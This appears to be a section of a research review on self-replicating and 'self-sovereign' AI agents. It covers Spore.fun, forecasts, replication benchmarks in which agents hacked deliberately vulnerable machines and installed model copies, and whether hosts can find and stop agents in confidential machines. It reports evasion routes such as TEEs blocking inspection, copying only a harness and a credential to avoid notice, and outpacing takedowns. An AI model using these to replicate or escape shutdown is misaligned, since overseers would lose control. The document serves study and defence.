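A host that owns the hardware might be able to extract an agent's keys by attacking its own machine, although some writers say nobody can. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. TEE.fail, an attack that recovered keys from current Intel and AMD servers, supports this view. However, few hosts have the skill to do this, and most would break their promises to customers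 by trying.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun's agents are the best-documented ones that both hold their own keys and produce further agents. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which offers TEEs on a distributed network of machines, launched Spore.fun publicly in December 2024.

Each agent ran in a TEE on an open-source harness called ElizaOS. It had its own wallet and X account, and it issued a cryptocurrency token that people could trade. The agent was supposed to pay for its computing out of its own funds. When the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, its program created a child with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

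In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the agents' posts from January to April 2025, blockchain records and two interviews with core developers. They counted 13 descendants: 2 in the second generation, 6 in the third, 4 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Spore.fun shows that agents can create further agents without a person approving each one, but only in a narrow sense. The developers wrote the rule for when to copy and the ordinary code that did the copying, so the model didn't have to work out how to replicate. The TEE protected the agents' keys but didn't do the copying. The developers also had to keep intervening to help later generations survive, twice changing the launch process because automated traders bought up new agents' tokens the moment they appeared.

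The agents also depended on companies outside the TEE. X limited how often the agents could post, required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend accounts it considered manipulative.

Published accounts disagree about whether the developers could stop the agents. The 2025 case study describes a "kill switch" that let them end any agent at will. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent once it is deployed, and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats this. Neither later paper explains the change. The case study is better evidence because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system, and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites it as the source for its own account of Spore.fun. Developers who cannot read an agent's keys may also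 still be able to shut it down.

### Forecasts of self-sovereign agents

Spore.fun is a running system, but much of the 2026 literature is about agents that don't exist yet. Qu and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* as one that earns money, buys its own computing, copies itself and adapts without a person. They describe four levels, the first of which is an ordinary agent that stops when its sponsor stops paying or revokes its credentials. At the second level, the agent pays its own costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it exists as a group of copies, so losing one machine doesn't end it. At the fourth, it also changes its own strategies and code when hosts respond.

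To reach the second level, an agent's expected income must at least cover its costs. To reach the third, the group must start working copies faster than other people shut them down:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

Suppose a group of 100 copies starts 6 new ones a day while hosts shut down 8. The group shrinks by 2 a day and is gone in 50 days if the rates hold. If hosts shut down only 4 a day, it grows by 2 a day. Better packaging could slightly raise the replication rate by making new copies more reliable. TEEs could lower the shutdown rate by making copies harder to find, while provenance could raise it by making known harnesses easier to recognise. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real values for either rate.

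Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists. Most of the partial examples they know of are fragile because they have one source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency. As evidence that it is hard for an agent to earn enough to keep running, they cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk, but covering costs every month is still much harder than completing one paid project.

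Hu and Rong are more worried about what happens once such agents are running. They distinguish an *accountability gap*, where nobody can find a responsible person, from an *incapacitation gap*, where a responsible person exists but can't stop the system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the service kept running.

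The comparison with Tornado Cash only partly works for AI agents. Thousands of computers each run a blockchain's programs, so losing one operator makes little difference. A large language model is far too demanding to run that way, so it needs particular machines that somebody can switch off. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that blockchains are built to stay available but don't by themselves keep anything secret, while TEEs can. An agent that combined the two could have a wallet that nobody can close, but someone could still unplug the machine it runs on. The survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a possible danger and leaves it to further research to determine which such threats are realistic.

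Other forecasts are even looser. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of design fiction about agents that keep trading after their owners die, built around an invented technical standard dated 2035. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that agents with no human owner will exist "sooner or later". It also observes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing, so even that unusually serious incident did not match these forecasts.

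### What replication experiments have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early set of replication tests, in April 2025. It split replication into abilities such as obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights and keeping a copy running, and tested five models on 86 tasks. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the parts. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. The models could rent cloud machines in the tests, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

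These results are out of date. They cover models from early 2025, and the test didn't require the whole process at once. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment that did. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the experiment was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI.

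Palisade told agents to replicate, gave them the software tools to do it, and pointed them at machines with deliberate security flaws. To succeed, an agent had to break in and start a working model there, together with a copy of its harness and instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade's paper, gives these success rates:

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
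|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6% to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

In the last two rows, GPT and Claude installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than of themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the researchers used Qwen as a stand-in because GPT and Claude have no access to their own weights. Success rates have still risen strikingly since May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 managed about 5%, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table. A successful copy could also attack the next machine and install another.

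Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports reservations from outside experts. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence considered the experiment a series of fairly standard break-in tasks and was more concerned about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached". The model files totaled about 119 gigabytes, and a company that monitors its network would probably notice a transfer that large. The experiment also tested whether agents could replicate when told to, not whether they would choose to.

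Neither RepliBench nor Palisade tested the effect of provenance or attestation. Palisade's results suggest that an agent can replicate without these tools, since the reported method did not depend on signed builds, reproducible builds or TEEs. A target machine that refused unapproved programs might have blocked the copies. Testing this would require having the same agents attack machines with and without the restriction.

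Palisade's agents had to move a whole model, which most agents in use today would not need to do. An agent that calls a remote model could replicate by copying only its harness and a credential, a small transfer that would be much harder to notice on a network. But every copy would depend on the model company, which could see its requests and cancel the credential.

### Stopping a machine that the host can't read

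The argument that these tools add little because copying was already easy is convincing for images, reproducible builds and automated signing. An agent that can find a machine, pay for it and keep a model running there has already solved harder problems than packaging a harness. These three tools also give hosts digests and records they would not otherwise have, so on balance they probably help hosts more than they help agents.

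The other side argues that sealed execution removes a host's means of inspection, and at least one large cloud company documents a real loss. Google Cloud's *Virtual Machine Threat Detection overview* describes a service that scans the memory of customers' virtual machines every 30 minutes for cryptocurrency-mining software and for malware that tampers with the operating system. The service runs outside the virtual machines, so an intruder inside one has difficulty interfering with it. The service doesn't support confidential virtual machines because it can't read their encrypted memory.

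It is less clear how much this matters for finding agents. The scanner detects known malicious software, and an official copy of a popular harness isn't malicious. A provider could in principle use the same technique to look for harnesses, but not on confidential machines. Providers of rented servers don't ordinarily read customers' files, though, so for most of them TEEs only remove an option they don't use.

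A host can also stop a machine without being able to read it. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that the host still creates and destroys confidential virtual machines and can deny them processor time, memory or network access at any time. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares four hardware designs, including Intel's and AMD's, and lists attacks that deny service to the customer's machine as out of scope for all four.

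Cloud companies have a commercial reason, independent of any concern about AI agents, to keep control over customers' machines. They need that control to share out resources. In a mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall (2023), one participant knew of no cloud provider that would accept hardware that took it away.

An ordinary cloud provider can still shut down an agent running in a TEE, as Hu and Rong agree, but it has to know which machine to stop. A provider with 10,000 confidential virtual machines, one of which runs an unwanted agent, can switch off any of them but can't look inside to find the right one. It would need a complaint from a victim, odd network traffic or a suspicious account to identify the machine. Switching that machine off would not reveal what the agent had been doing or where its other copies were, and any copy that had the wallet key could still spend the money.

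ANSSI mentions one partial exception to this secrecy. The processor has to start from unencrypted code, so a host may be able to read the first program a customer loads. But that program can be small and fetch the rest from encrypted storage, in which case the host learns very little.

Shutdown is less useful on networks such as Phala's, which spread work over machines with many owners. According to Hu and Rong, these owners can't know what is running in their machines' TEEs. An owner can unplug a machine but has no particular reason to, and an agent with money can rent another one elsewhere. Stopping the agent for good would take cooperation between many small operators who may never have heard of each other. The case against sealed execution is most persuasive here, although Spore.fun, the main example, had a kill switch and lost nearly all its agents within five months.

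Hu and Rong suggest research into networks that resist arbitrary interference but still allow intervention under agreed conditions. They also point out that agents on these networks still depend on token markets for income and on machine owners for computing, which gives other people some influence over them even when nobody can read their memory.

A host that offers sealed machines has to do more of its checking before they start. It can ask for attestation that the customer is running approved software, or check the customer's identity. Identity checks were among the obstacles that stopped the models in RepliBench, though no one seems to have published a repeat with current models. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated compute purchases, which a provider can do from its own billing records without looking inside the machine.
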